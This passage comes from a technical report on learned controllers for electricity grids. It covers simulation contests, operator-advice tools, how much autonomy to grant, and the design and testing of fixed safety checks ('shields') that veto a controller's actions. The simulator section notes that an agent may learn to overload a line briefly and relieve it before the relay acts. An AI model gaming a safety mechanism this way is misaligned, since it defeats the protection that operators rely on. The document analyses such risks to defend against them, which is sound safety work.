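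At each step, the agent receives the demand, the generators' output, the line loadings and the present connections. It can then rearrange a substation, switch a line or, in some contests, adjust generators and storage. By default, it can change at most one substation and one line per step. It can also simulate an action before taking it.

An episode ends when the scenario is over, often after a simulated week or more. It ends early, with a "game over", if part of the demand loses its supply or the power-flow calculation has no solution. Impossible instructions can also end it. *Parameters*, a page of the documentation for the Grid2Op simulator, gives an example in which the agent's use of storage and cuts to renewable output would require generators to raise their output by 110 MW in one step, when they can raise it by only 100 MW. Under the default rules, this ends the episode. Researchers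 can choose a setting that instead trims the action to what the generators can manage. The documentation describes this as a bit like cheating, because the simulator uses exact information about what will happen next.

The simulator also disconnects overloaded lines. Suppose a line has a limit of 150 amperes and carries 160. With the default settings, Grid2Op disconnects it after two steps above the limit, or about ten minutes. If researchers set the threshold for immediate disconnection at twice the limit, the line trips at once when the current passes 300 amperes. It then stays out of service for ten steps. *Power Grid 101*, an introduction for contestants, explains that overloaded lines are disconnected automatically because a hot line could sag into a tree.

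Agents therefore train with a crude relay already in place. It is stricter about small overloads than US loadability rules generally allow a real line relay to be. It is also more reliable, because every line follows the same timing rule and none of these settings makes a relay fail or trip by mistake, so agents trained this way get no practice with hidden failures.

The relay can also shape what the agent learns. If the score depends mainly on keeping the grid running, an agent may learn to overload a line for one step and relieve it before the relay acts. Researchers can switch the relay off with a single setting, and an agent trained without it may learn to ignore overloads unless the score penalises them. Anyone who adds a veto layer later needs to know whether the relay was on during training and how the score treated overloads.

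Like a real relay, the simulated one does not enforce N-1 security, but Grid2Op can add simulated attacks on the grid, which give an agent some reason to prepare for the loss of a component. Grid2Op can also reward an agent for raising an alarm shortly before a game over. An alarm well outside the set time window earns nothing, so an agent can't collect the reward by warning constantly.

### What success in simulation shows

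In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020), Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues trained an agent on one carefully chosen scenario. The agent could then run a 14-bus test grid for a simulated week using only switching actions. The team, which included staff from TenneT and RTE, presented the agent as a simple baseline.

*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* points out that learned switching agents often settle on doing nothing, because the normal configuration is usually good enough and better ones are rare. Doing nothing may well be correct most of the time, but it makes an agent's average performance a poor guide to how it will perform in the few hours when the grid needs intervention.

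Grid Mind is a learned voltage controller whose performance depends heavily on how hard the test is. Diao, Wang and colleagues trained it on a 14-bus grid with five generators (*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). The agent could set each generator to one of five voltages between 95 and 105 per cent of normal, which allows 3,125 combinations. They created 10,000 operating conditions by varying each load between 80 and 120 per cent of its original level. In a second test they also removed one of four lines at random. After several hundred attempts, the agent usually corrected every voltage with a single action.

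*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020), a follow-up, reports that three generators in the standard version of the test grid start above the acceptable voltage, and that the agent had learned just two sets of voltages that worked in every scenario. These findings make the earlier result look less impressive, since an engineer could have written those settings into a fixed rule.

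State Grid Corporation of China sponsored Grid Mind, but the 2019 paper reports only simulated tests, so it doesn't show that the controller has run a live Chinese grid. In the proposed design, human operators verify each action before it takes effect.

### Tools that advise operators

TenneT uses a switching tool called GridOptions in its control room. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. The first version covers nine controllable substations on the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid and has about an hour each evening to produce plans for the next day (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*).

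The tool first reduces the problem by allowing no more than three open couplers. If each of the nine substations could be split in ten ways, this restriction would cut the number of configurations from about 2.4 billion to 87,691. The tool uses the fast linear model to calculate the flows in each configuration, both with the grid intact and after each listed loss. It keeps a selection of configurations that stay within the limits, preferring those that do so for many hours.

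Next, the tool looks for good sequences of configurations. If 100 configurations were available in each of 24 hours, there would be 10^48 possible sequences, but only 230,000 moves from one hour's configuration to the next. A standard shortest-path algorithm scores each move on line loadings and the amount of switching, then finds the sequence with the lowest total. The tool repeats this with different weights on the objectives and selects 20 to 30 varied plans. It then tests them for N-1 security with the full alternating-current model, in commercial software that operators already use. The operator compares the results and chooses a plan.

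GridOptions works without a trained decision rule because TenneT limited the area, the number of open couplers and the urgency. The case for learning is stronger with a larger grid or a shorter deadline, but conventional search is improving too. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) applies an evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies and selects promising configurations, to operational data from European grids and aims to finish within 15 minutes. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) considers learned methods promising for fast advice, but notes that they generally can't supply an exact set of the best trade-offs for a given day.

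Operators may reject a plan that passes every calculation. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed configurations to operators and asked whether they would use them and, if not, why not. They then turned the answers into constraints for the software. This moves some of the operators' judgement into fixed rules, but the rules cover only the objections the operators raised.

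The AlphaZero project built a learned counterpart to these tools. Its demonstration assistant suggests switching actions in less than a second, shows their likely effects and leaves the decision to the operator.

NESO's survey suggests that few such learned tools have reached daily use. It found switching tools at least partly in operation at 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States. In most cases, support staff run the simulations and advise the control room. Only a handful of operators had begun to introduce machine learning. The survey lists automatic execution of 95 per cent of switching actions as a feature of the most advanced products, but concludes that current tools are used only in test environments or for limited control-room support. None handles line loads, voltages and stability together, automatically and at scale.

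Utilities and grid operators have so far used language-model tools to work with documents and data. Dairyland Power Cooperative, a US utility, introduced a private generative AI service called VoltWrite in 2025, and field inspectors use it through augmented-reality glasses. California's grid operator is piloting Genie, an AI assistant from the software company OATI, to help staff who would otherwise sift through outage reports by hand. Stewart and colleagues describe both projects. The assistant doesn't operate grid equipment in either one, but a wrong summary could still mislead an operator who does.

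### Tools that act by themselves

Swissgrid pays power stations and other providers to make up the difference when generation and demand deviate from schedule. In the company article *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, Steiner describes a tool that predicts how much of this balancing energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. Operators regularly check the results.

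The tool began as a recommendation system that staff hardly used, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help run it, then automated it between January and May 2025. Steiner calls the whole tool AI without explaining which parts are learned. A trained model could produce the forecast while ordinary optimisation selects the offers, so the case is clear evidence of automation but weaker evidence of learned control.

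On lower-voltage lines, Stewart and colleagues report that Entergy Louisiana uses AI with smart-meter data to predict transformer failures, and that its system has prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems. Here too, they do not distinguish the learned predictions from the logic that operates the switches.

| System | Where it runs | Trained decision rule? | Who decides |
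|---|---|---|---|
| Grid2Op agents | Simulation | Usually | The agent |
| Grid Mind | Simulation in 2019 | Yes | Operators, in the proposed design |
| GridOptions | Dutch control room | No | Operators |
| Tools in NESO's survey | 13 grid operators | In a few early cases | Mostly operators |
| Swissgrid's balancing tool | Swiss control room | Unclear | The software |
| Entergy Louisiana's system | Local distribution grid | For predictions; otherwise unclear | The software, for some switching |

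### How much authority to give them

Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. Under full human control, the software informs and recommends, while people carry out every action. Under joint control, people and the software can both act. Under full AI control, people direct automatic functions and step in when something fails. GridOptions operates under full human control, and the researchers want it to be shown to be reliable, robust and explainable before anyone tries the other two arrangements. They also say it still lacks measures of its uncertainty. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based on work at TenneT, likewise describes the tools in control rooms as assistants.

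US institutions take a similar position. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as a source of recommendations for operators, and *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), from the national laboratory PNNL, keeps human expertise in the loop. Stewart and colleagues would let AI write outage messages to customers unsupervised, but not control a transmission breaker. They cite a NERC report warning that people often assume AI reasons as they do. An operator who makes that mistake may approve an action for reasons that had nothing to do with why the software chose it.

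The main argument for more autonomy is speed. In *AINETUS*, a presentation on a European project that includes RTE and TenneT, Bessa argues that conventional tools can be too slow for real-time actions such as switching, although humans remain accountable. Stewart and colleagues add that refusing to use AI is also risky, because grids are becoming too complex for people to analyse unaided. But they rate the consequences of doing without it as high for fault detection and only moderate for autonomous control.

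The strength of the argument depends on the emergency. Relays already clear short circuits without waiting for an operator. The Iberian blackout moved too fast for operators, but the inquiry recommended automatic switching of reactors, which doesn't need a learned controller. Operators often have more time to deal with overloads. If a line can carry its emergency load for 15 minutes and an assistant suggests a remedy in one second, an operator still has nearly 15 minutes to examine it. With 30 such problems at once, the operator would have 30 seconds for each, and human approval could become a formality.

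Stewart and colleagues recommend a gradual transition. A utility would first run the software alongside its operators without acting on the output, then let operators approve its suggestions, and finally automate particular functions once the software had met a clear standard, such as 99 per cent of its recommendations proving correct.

That figure would be a weak test for a controller that decides every five minutes, because it allows about three errors in 288 decisions a day. If the grid needs no intervention 99 per cent of the time, an agent that always recommends doing nothing would pass. A useful trial would have to count the difficult cases separately and weight each error by the damage it could cause.

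The same report advises using simple rules to catch recommendations that would break a limit, but suggests that utilities could relax these checks as trust in the software grows. A good record alone would not justify relaxing them, because a learned controller, like the relay near Niagara, could perform well for years before it meets conditions that expose a weakness.

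## Designing a fixed check that can refuse a learned controller's action

Engineers can train a controller to avoid overloads by lowering its score whenever it causes one. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) also includes N-1 limits in the score, with weights set by hand. A penalty makes the controller less likely to choose a dangerous action but does not rule it out. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for grid controllers, reports that agents trained under explicit operating constraints performed poorly and still missed the required safety thresholds.

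A veto layer applies its rule to the action, regardless of what the controller has learned. Its designers must decide what counts as unsafe, which model will predict the result of an action, how far ahead to look, where to put the check and what to do after a refusal.

### What counts as unsafe

Suppose a learned controller on the three-bus grid, where consumers need 150 MW, proposes 120 MW from bus 1 and 30 MW from bus 2.

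| Line | Limit | Flow under the proposal | Flow after losing line 1-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2 | 80 MW | 30 MW | 120 MW |
| 1-3 | 160 MW | 90 MW | Out of service |
| 2-3 | 160 MW | 60 MW | 150 MW |

A check on present flows approves this dispatch because the highest loading is 0.56. An N-1 check refuses it because losing line 1-3 would put 120 MW on a line rated for 80 MW. The N-1 check substitutes a dispatch of 80 MW from bus 1 and 70 MW from bus 2, which raises the cost from $3,900 to $5,100 an hour.

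The N-1 rule also sets a minimum for bus 1. If line 2-3 fails, everything bus 2 produces has to cross line 1-2, so bus 2 can't produce more than 80 MW either. Only dispatches with 70 to 80 MW from bus 1 pass.

Some dangers, such as a faulty sensor, cannot be excluded completely. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that allow an action if its risk stays below a threshold. The shield calculates this risk as the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, assuming the controller acts as safely as possible after this action.

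Under that assumption, a shield can allow a large total risk. In one of their examples, the chance of reaching a bad state within four steps must not exceed 10 per cent. At each step, the controller can choose a harmless action or one with a 10 per cent risk. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the controller could still choose the harmless one from then on. A controller that takes the risky action at all four steps has a 34 per cent chance of reaching a bad state.

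A dispatch controller that decides every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. Even a one-in-a-million risk at each decision adds up to about 10 per cent a year, so engineers need to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each action.

### Which model predicts the result

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that give hard safety guarantees. All of these methods need a model that covers every safety-relevant way the real system might behave. The model can be much simpler than the real system if it allows for the errors that simplifying introduces.

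For line flows, engineers can use the fast linear model and tighten the limits. On the three-bus grid, a margin of 5 per cent lowers the limit on line 1-2 to 76 MW, which leaves a range of only 74 to 76 MW for bus 1. If the margin exceeds 6.25 per cent, the limit falls below 75 MW, and no dispatch can both supply the consumers and pass the check.

Malik's shield leaves little or no margin on line loading. The paper's main text gives 1.0 as the usual threshold, and the appendix gives 0.98, a margin of 2 per cent. Neither would allow for the largest errors of a linear flow model. The shield avoids those errors by using the simulator's own alternating-current model, which a real control room would have to replace with an approximation.

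Even an exact flow model leaves out changes in frequency, which need their own model and their own check.

### How far ahead to look

A check that looks only one step ahead can approve a series of actions that leads to a state with no safe action left. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning in Power Systems*, raise this objection to an earlier method. Malik also proposes looking several steps ahead, particularly for overloads that develop slowly.

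In the three-bus grid, a one-step check that uses the temporary rating can let the controller delay corrective dispatch too long. Line 1-2 may carry 110 MW for 15 minutes, and the generators can move 10 MW of production from bus 1 to bus 2 in each five-minute step. If line 1-3 failed while bus 1 was producing 110 MW, the check would let the controller wait one step, because line 1-2 may still carry 110 MW five minutes later. But the generators could then move only 20 MW in the remaining ten minutes, so line 1-2 would still be carrying 90 MW when its temporary rating ran out.

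A shield can avoid this by working backwards from the unsafe states. Könighofer and colleagues describe the procedure as a game between the controller and its environment:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Find the states from which, whatever the controller does, the environment could force a move into a dangerous state. Mark these as dangerous too.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds no more states.

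The states left over are safe, and the shield allows any action that is certain to keep the system among them. On the three-bus grid, the unsafe states are those in which line 1-3 is out, the 15 minutes are over and bus 1 is still producing more than 80 MW. Working backwards in five-minute steps gives these limits:

| Time left on the temporary rating | Highest safe output at bus 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 80 MW |
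| 5 minutes | 90 MW |
| 10 minutes | 100 MW |
| 15 minutes | 110 MW |

Line 1-3 could fail at any moment, before the generators have started to change their output, so bus 1's limit is 110 MW even while the line is in service, the same as in the corrective dispatch. If bus 1 is at 110 MW and the controller proposes 120 MW, the shield refuses, even though every line is well within its limit.

The guarantee holds only for the model. If the generator at bus 2 can really add only 1 MW a minute, bus 1 will still be producing 95 MW after 15 minutes and line 1-2 will be overloaded, even though the shield would have allowed every action. Könighofer and colleagues note that their own shield does not prevent the controller from reaching a state that the model wrongly treats as harmless.

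The backward calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, which can be enormous. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for models with billions of states, but the contest grid described earlier has about 10^160 configurations. Engineers can shrink the model by leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as fuel prices, but for a whole transmission grid they usually have to simulate forwards from the present state instead.

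A forward simulation can guarantee safety beyond the period it covers if it ends in a safe state. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) describes a filter that accepts an action only if it can find a backup plan for the steps after it. The plan must stay within all limits and end in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe. If the filter can't find a new plan at the next step, it carries out the rest of the old one.

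For the three-bus grid at 110 MW, the backup plan would be to move 10 MW in each of the three steps after line 1-3 fails. The plan has to be ready before the failure and start immediately after it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out in *Predictive control barrier functions* that small differences between the model and the real system can still leave the filter without a valid plan. They add a second calculation with softened limits, which always has a solution and guides the system back to states where the original filter works.

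### Keeping frequency within its limits

Frequency can leave its limits within seconds, so engineers do as much of the calculation as possible in advance. One approach is to find a robust controlled-invariant set. From every state in such a set, the controller has at least one action that keeps the system inside the set under any disturbance within an assumed bound.

Suppose frequency may deviate from normal by at most 0.1 hertz. In each short time step, a battery can raise or lower it by up to 0.05 hertz, and changes in demand can raise or lower it by up to 0.04 hertz. At a deviation of +0.1 hertz, the battery must lower frequency by at least 0.04 hertz to be sure of staying within the limit. It can do this, so the whole range from −0.1 to +0.1 hertz is invariant.

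If demand could move frequency by 0.06 hertz, the battery might fall short by 0.01 hertz at every step. No range would then be safe indefinitely, however well the controller had learned its task.

Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, built a learned frequency controller around a set of this kind. They calculated a large invariant set for a simple linear controller, then trained a neural network to improve on that controller's performance while keeping the grid's state inside the set. They tested the network on a simulated 9-bus grid with three conventional generators and three controllable resources, such as batteries, in time steps of 0.05 seconds.

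The neural network produces numbers between −1 and 1, and a fixed formula converts them into safe actions. In the battery example, at a deviation of +0.1 hertz, the safe actions lower frequency by 0.04 to 0.05 hertz. If the linear controller would lower it by 0.045 hertz, the formula converts outputs of −1, 0 and 1 into reductions of 0.05, 0.045 and 0.04 hertz. Every output becomes a safe action, so the system never has to refuse one or solve an optimisation problem while it runs. The guarantee depends on the assumed bound on disturbances and on the linear model of the grid. Tabas and Zhang leave changes in the grid's connections to future work.

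Another approach uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach a boundary. Suppose frequency must stay above 59.5 hertz, and its rate of fall in hertz per second may not exceed its distance from that limit in hertz. It may then fall at up to 0.4 hertz per second at 59.9 hertz, but at only 0.1 hertz per second at 59.6 hertz.

In the earlier example of a 60-hertz grid with H equal to 4 seconds, losing 5 per cent of generation makes frequency fall at 0.375 hertz per second. The filter does nothing until frequency reaches 59.875 hertz. By 59.6 hertz, it has to supply extra power equal to about 3.7 per cent of generation to slow the fall enough.

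*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) presents filters like this for inverters, the power electronics that connect solar farms and batteries to the grid. The ideal filter would need information from the whole grid. The practical version uses only the frequency and its rate of change at each inverter, and Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese calculate how far its results can depart from the ideal filter's.

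They also analyse what happens when the inverters run out of spare power. A filter can then calculate the right correction and still fail because the equipment can't deliver it. If the inverters in the example can supply only 3 per cent and other generators do not respond, a shortfall of 2 per cent remains, and frequency keeps falling at 0.15 hertz per second and goes below 59.5 hertz.

*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating the rate of change of frequency directly from measurements can amplify noise, so engineers have to design the measuring equipment and the filter together.

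### Where the check sits and how it changes an action

Engineers can place a check before or after the controller chooses an action. The check can correct one action at a time or hand control to a different controller. The table shows how four designs would handle the proposal of 120 and 30 MW on the three-bus grid.

| Design | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Action masking | The controller can choose only 70 to 80 MW for bus 1 | The check has to identify the safe actions in advance |
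| Action replacement | A prepared dispatch, such as 75 MW from each generator | The prepared dispatch may not suit the present grid |
| Action projection | 80 MW from bus 1 and 70 MW from bus 2 | The result lies at the edge of what is safe |
| Simplex | Trusted software takes over and sends 80 and 70 MW | The trusted software must be able to recover from every permitted state |

**Action masking** offers the controller only safe actions. If the controller sets the output of bus 1 in steps of 10 MW, the mask leaves 70 and 80 MW. The controller still makes the final choice and can pick the cheaper one. If the steps are 50 MW, the mask leaves no actions, although safe dispatches exist between the steps. The check also has to test many actions the controller would never choose, which can take too long on a large grid.

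**Action replacement** tests only the controller's proposed action and, if it fails, substitutes a known safe one. In some versions, the controller ranks its possible actions and the check carries out the highest-ranked safe one, which preserves more of what the controller has learned. Others choose a safe action at random or use a fixed fail-safe controller. Krasowski and colleagues consider the fail-safe controller the only practical choice when time is short. In their tests on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, all the methods kept the systems safe, and replacement gave the best average performance. A power grid is much more complex, so replacement may not perform best there.

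**Action projection** finds the safe action closest to the proposed one:

minimise the distance between a′ and a, on condition that a′ is safe

Here a is the proposed action and a′ is the action the check sends. The method suits continuous quantities such as generator output. For switching actions, the meaning of "closest" is less obvious, and Malik counts how many control settings differ between a and a′.

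Projection tends to leave the system at the edge of the safe region. On the three-bus grid, every proposal above 80 MW for bus 1 becomes 80 MW. If line 1-3 then fails, line 1-2 will be at its limit, so even a small model error could lead to an overload. A controller that often proposes too much will keep the grid at that edge for hours, so projection needs a margin more than the other designs do.

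**Simplex** switches between two complete controllers, one that performs well but is too complex to verify and one that is simple and trusted. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Crenshaw (2008), the aim is to combine the safety of the simple controller with the features of the complex one.

The switching rule in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) rejects any command from the complex controller that might make the system unstable and allows the rest, so it does not need to determine whether a command is a good one. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses rules developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within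 the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied this design to a simulated microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own. A neural network controlled the voltage of a solar inverter. The backup was a droop controller, a conventional device that adjusts its output in proportion to a measured deviation.

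A barrier certificate, a function that is negative in every unsafe state, proved that the droop controller could keep the voltage within 3 per cent of its target. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the software predicts the function's value one step ahead and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. It switches to the droop controller if the result is zero or less, or if the system might leave the range of states for which that error bound is valid.

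The researchers tested the rule with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The software switched away from it about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have crossed its limit. The software returns control to the neural network only when another switch appears unlikely for several steps, so that the two controllers don't keep alternating.

The controller's location also caused a delay in the experiment. The neural network ran on a computer outside the campus, and each exchange with the simulator took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than the control step, so every action arrived one step late. A check has to predict an action's effect from the state in which the action will take effect, which may differ from the state the controller saw.

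On a transmission grid, the trusted controller could be the existing security-constrained dispatch software. Engineers can also place a check closer to the generators. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* suggests a filter that would supervise automatic generation control, which adjusts generators every few seconds, and change its commands when a line is about to exceed its limit. The filter would catch overloads that appear between runs of the dispatch software. It would also catch bad commands from other sources, because it checks commands just before they reach the generators.

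### When refusing an action leaves the grid in danger

Refusing the proposal of 120 and 30 MW is easy if the grid is already running at 80 and 70 MW, because the operators can keep that dispatch. Refusing is much harder after a failure. Suppose line 1-3 has tripped while bus 1 was producing 110 MW and bus 2 was producing 40 MW. Line 1-2 now carries 110 MW, a loading of 1.375.

The controller proposes 100 and 50 MW, the largest correction the generators can make in five minutes. A check that forbids any loading above 1 predicts a loading of 1.25 and refuses. If its fallback action is to do nothing, the loading stays at 1.375, and the same thing happens at the next step. The line is still overloaded when the 15 minutes run out. It eventually sags into a tree or reaches the setting of an overload relay, and its breaker opens. Bus 3 then loses the 110 MW.

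The check has followed its rule throughout and blocked the only way to prevent the outage. An N-1 check would not help, because it would refuse every proposal. With line 1-3 gone, all the power for bus 3 arrives over line 2-3, so losing that line would black out bus 3 under any dispatch.

Malik's paper describes two fallbacks. In the main text, the shield searches a short list of actions known to reduce overloads, including cautious changes to generation, and chooses the one closest to the controller's proposal. In the appendix, the shield replaces every refused action with "do nothing", and the controller can only disconnect a line or leave the grid alone. On the damaged three-bus grid, the appendix version has no useful action, because opening line 1-2 would cut off bus 1 and opening line 2-3 would black out bus 3.

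A better rule would compare the proposed action with the fallback, using the same model for both. If neither satisfies the limits, the check should allow the less harmful one. Here it would accept 100 and 50 MW, because the resulting loading of 1.25 is lower than the fallback's 1.375. After two more steps, the generators would reach 80 and 70 MW just as the temporary rating ran out.

Könighofer and colleagues also say designers must define a fallback for states outside the safe region. They suggest a prepared action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available. A power grid has no resting state like that of a landed drone, because consumers keep drawing power and the overloaded line keeps heating up. The closest equivalent is to disconnect some customers, which harms them but limits the outage. If the operators cut demand at bus 3 by 30 MW and lowered bus 1 to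 80 MW, line 1-2 would be back within its limit without help from bus 2.

A fallback action must be safe from the grid's present state, and the equipment must be able to carry it out in time. The dispatch of 80 and 70 MW was a good fallback for the first proposal, but after line 1-3 trips, the generators need 15 minutes to reach it. The check should confirm that such a fallback exists before it approves each action, while there is still time to use it.

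### When the recorded network is wrong

Now suppose line 1-3 is working and line 2-3 is out of service, but the software still lists line 2-3 as connected. The controller proposes 80 and 70 MW, and the check approves the proposal.

| Line | Flow in the model | Real flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2 | 3 MW towards bus 2 | 70 MW towards bus 1 |
| 1-3 | 77 MW | 150 MW |
| 2-3 | 73 MW | 0 MW |

Every real flow is within its limit, so nothing trips. But line 1-3 is now the only connection to bus 3. According to the model, the grid could lose that line and still supply all the consumers, but losing it would actually black out bus 3.

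Comparing the predicted flows with meter readings could reveal this error, since the meter on line 1-3 would read 150 MW instead of the predicted 77 MW. The check should stop using its model when the two differ by more than measurement error can explain. A more cautious threshold or a longer simulation would not reveal the error, because both would use the same wrong network. No dispatch would make the real grid N-1 secure, so operators would have to restore line 2-3 or prepare for the loss of bus 3.

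Even a very good check needs relays behind it, because relays clear short circuits and respond to the actual current even when the check's model is wrong. With line 2-3 out, for example, a relay would disconnect line 1-3 during a short circuit. Bus 3 would lose its supply, but the relay would limit damage to the equipment needed to restore it.

Each relay trip also changes the network that the check has to model. The state estimator normally takes about a minute to record the change, and until it does, the check may predict flows on lines that are no longer connected. During that time, the check should approve only emergency actions prepared in advance. Most temporary line ratings last long enough to allow for the delay.

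## Testing the check before relying on it

In some of the three-bus examples, the veto layer applied its rule correctly and still left the grid in danger. Engineers can find such cases only by running the learned controller, the check and the fallback action together and seeing what happens to the grid. They also need several measures, because the system can score well on any one of them for the wrong reason.

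### What to measure

Most studies count how many steps the simulated grid survives before it collapses. Long survival may be due to the check, but it may also be due to good decisions by the controller or an easy test. Peak line loading shows how close the grid came to an overload. The number of refusals shows how often the check intervened, but testers must simulate the refused actions to learn whether the refusals were necessary.

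Suppose a controller proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 would cause an overload:

| | Would cause an overload | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90 | 200 |
| Approved | 10 | 9,700 |

The check catches 90 per cent of the dangerous actions, but more than two-thirds of its refusals are needless. If each of the 200 needless refusals raises the cost of dispatch by $1,200 an hour for five minutes, together they cost $20,000. Only 0.1 per cent of the approvals are unsafe, but a controller that decides every five minutes makes 10,000 decisions in about five weeks, so the check would approve an unsafe action every three or four days.

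Unsafe approvals are easy to miss because people don't normally review what the check has passed. In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) measured a similar error in N-1 screening. To save time, screening software can use outage factors to identify losses that look harmless, then run the full alternating-current model only on the rest. On a stressed 1,354-bus test grid, 33.5 per cent of the skipped losses would have overloaded a line. A 10 per cent safety margin did not help, because the linear model behind these factors was badly wrong about many of the losses it rated as safe.

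Manoharan's remedy is to run the full model on a random sample of losses at every decision. The software then skips only losses whose predicted danger is below a threshold the sample supports. This cut the share of skipped losses that were dangerous to 1.1 per cent and took 47 per cent of the work of a complete check. The method only limits the error rate, so it can't replace a full N-1 check where operators must test every listed loss. Testers can use the same idea on any veto layer by running a slower, more exact calculation on a random sample of the actions it approves.

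Tests should measure a check's worst-case computing time as well as its average. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99 per cent of a contest controller's decisions took less than 0.77 seconds, but the slowest took 10.2 seconds. A 10-second delay is acceptable when decisions are five minutes apart, but would be far too slow for a check on grid frequency.

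### What Malik's experiments show

Malik tested the shield in episodes of up to 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours if each step represents five minutes. Some controllers were hierarchical, meaning a neural network chose a switching goal and a lower level carried it out. The table gives averages per episode.

| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus grid, normal conditions | Unshielded | 164.3 | 0.92 | None |
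| | Shielded | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not given |
| | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | Not given |
| 14-bus grid, forced line outages | Unshielded | 50.4 | 1.21 | None |
| | Shielded | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical, shielded | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Unshielded | 200.0 | 0.88 | None |
| | Shield without hierarchy | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical, unshielded | 200.0 | 0.98 | None |
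| | Hierarchical, shielded | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After forced outages, the shielded agent survived about three times as long as the unshielded one, which is the best evidence for the shield. But peak line loading still averaged 1.14, above the limit of 1, although the shield was supposed to reject any action that would lead to an overload. A forced outage can overload a line before the controller acts, and if no available action relieves the overload, there is no safe action for the shield to approve.

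With a random agent in control, the grid collapsed after an average of 102 steps, even with the shield in place and no forced outages. This contradicts Malik's description of safety as an invariant that holds however good or bad the controller is. The grid probably collapsed because the shield looked only one step ahead. Each disconnection could pass that test while the grid gradually lost the lines it would need when demand rose.

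The hierarchical controller with a shield survived every stressed episode, but the shield refused only about five actions across the 20 episodes. Malik reports no run of the hierarchical controller without its shield on the stressed grid, so it is unclear whether those refusals prevented collapses or the controller would have survived without them.

The large grid was too easy a test to settle the question, since every controller survived all 200 steps. The shield lowered the hierarchical controller's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87, but the simple agent reached only 0.88 without a shield. The shield also refused 10 to 12 actions per episode (the two results tables differ) even though there was no collapse to prevent, so some of those refusals were probably needless.

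According to the appendix, the controllers could only disconnect one line or do nothing, so the experiments do not test a shield over generator dispatch. They do not test an N-1 check either, and readers can't tell which of the paper's two fallbacks produced the results.

### Removing one safeguard at a time

Krame Kadurha and colleagues made the kind of comparison that the stressed 14-bus tests lacked. They built a controller for a 118-bus contest grid from fixed rules, optimisation and simulation, with no learned decision rule. They then removed one component at a time and ran each version on the same 764 simulated weeks with the same random seeds.

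The controller normally simulates the next 10 minutes, but one component, a safeguard, looks further ahead. If a line is overloaded and the grid would not last 40 minutes after the chosen action, the safeguard looks for an action that would keep the grid running longer. The controller completed 706 weeks with the safeguard and 688 without it.

This small difference is informative because the runs are paired. In 34 weeks the controller finished only with the safeguard, and in 16 it finished only without it. If the safeguard made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.5 per cent of the time. So looking further ahead probably helps, although it seems to have made things worse in some of the 16 weeks.

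The same tests show that an unreliable optimiser can be useful when its proposals are checked first. On its own, a standard dispatch optimiser completed only 70 of the 764 weeks, and in 485 it failed because its proposals required changes that the generators could not make. The larger controller, which simulated the optimiser's proposals before using them, completed 706 weeks with the optimiser and 631 without it.

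### Checking the next outage as well

Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, added an N-1 check to a learned switching agent. They first ran a simple agent that simulated every available action and took the one with the lowest peak loading. They then trained a neural network on how well each action had worked, not only on which had worked best. The network ranks 2,030 switching actions whenever any line's loading exceeds 0.9.

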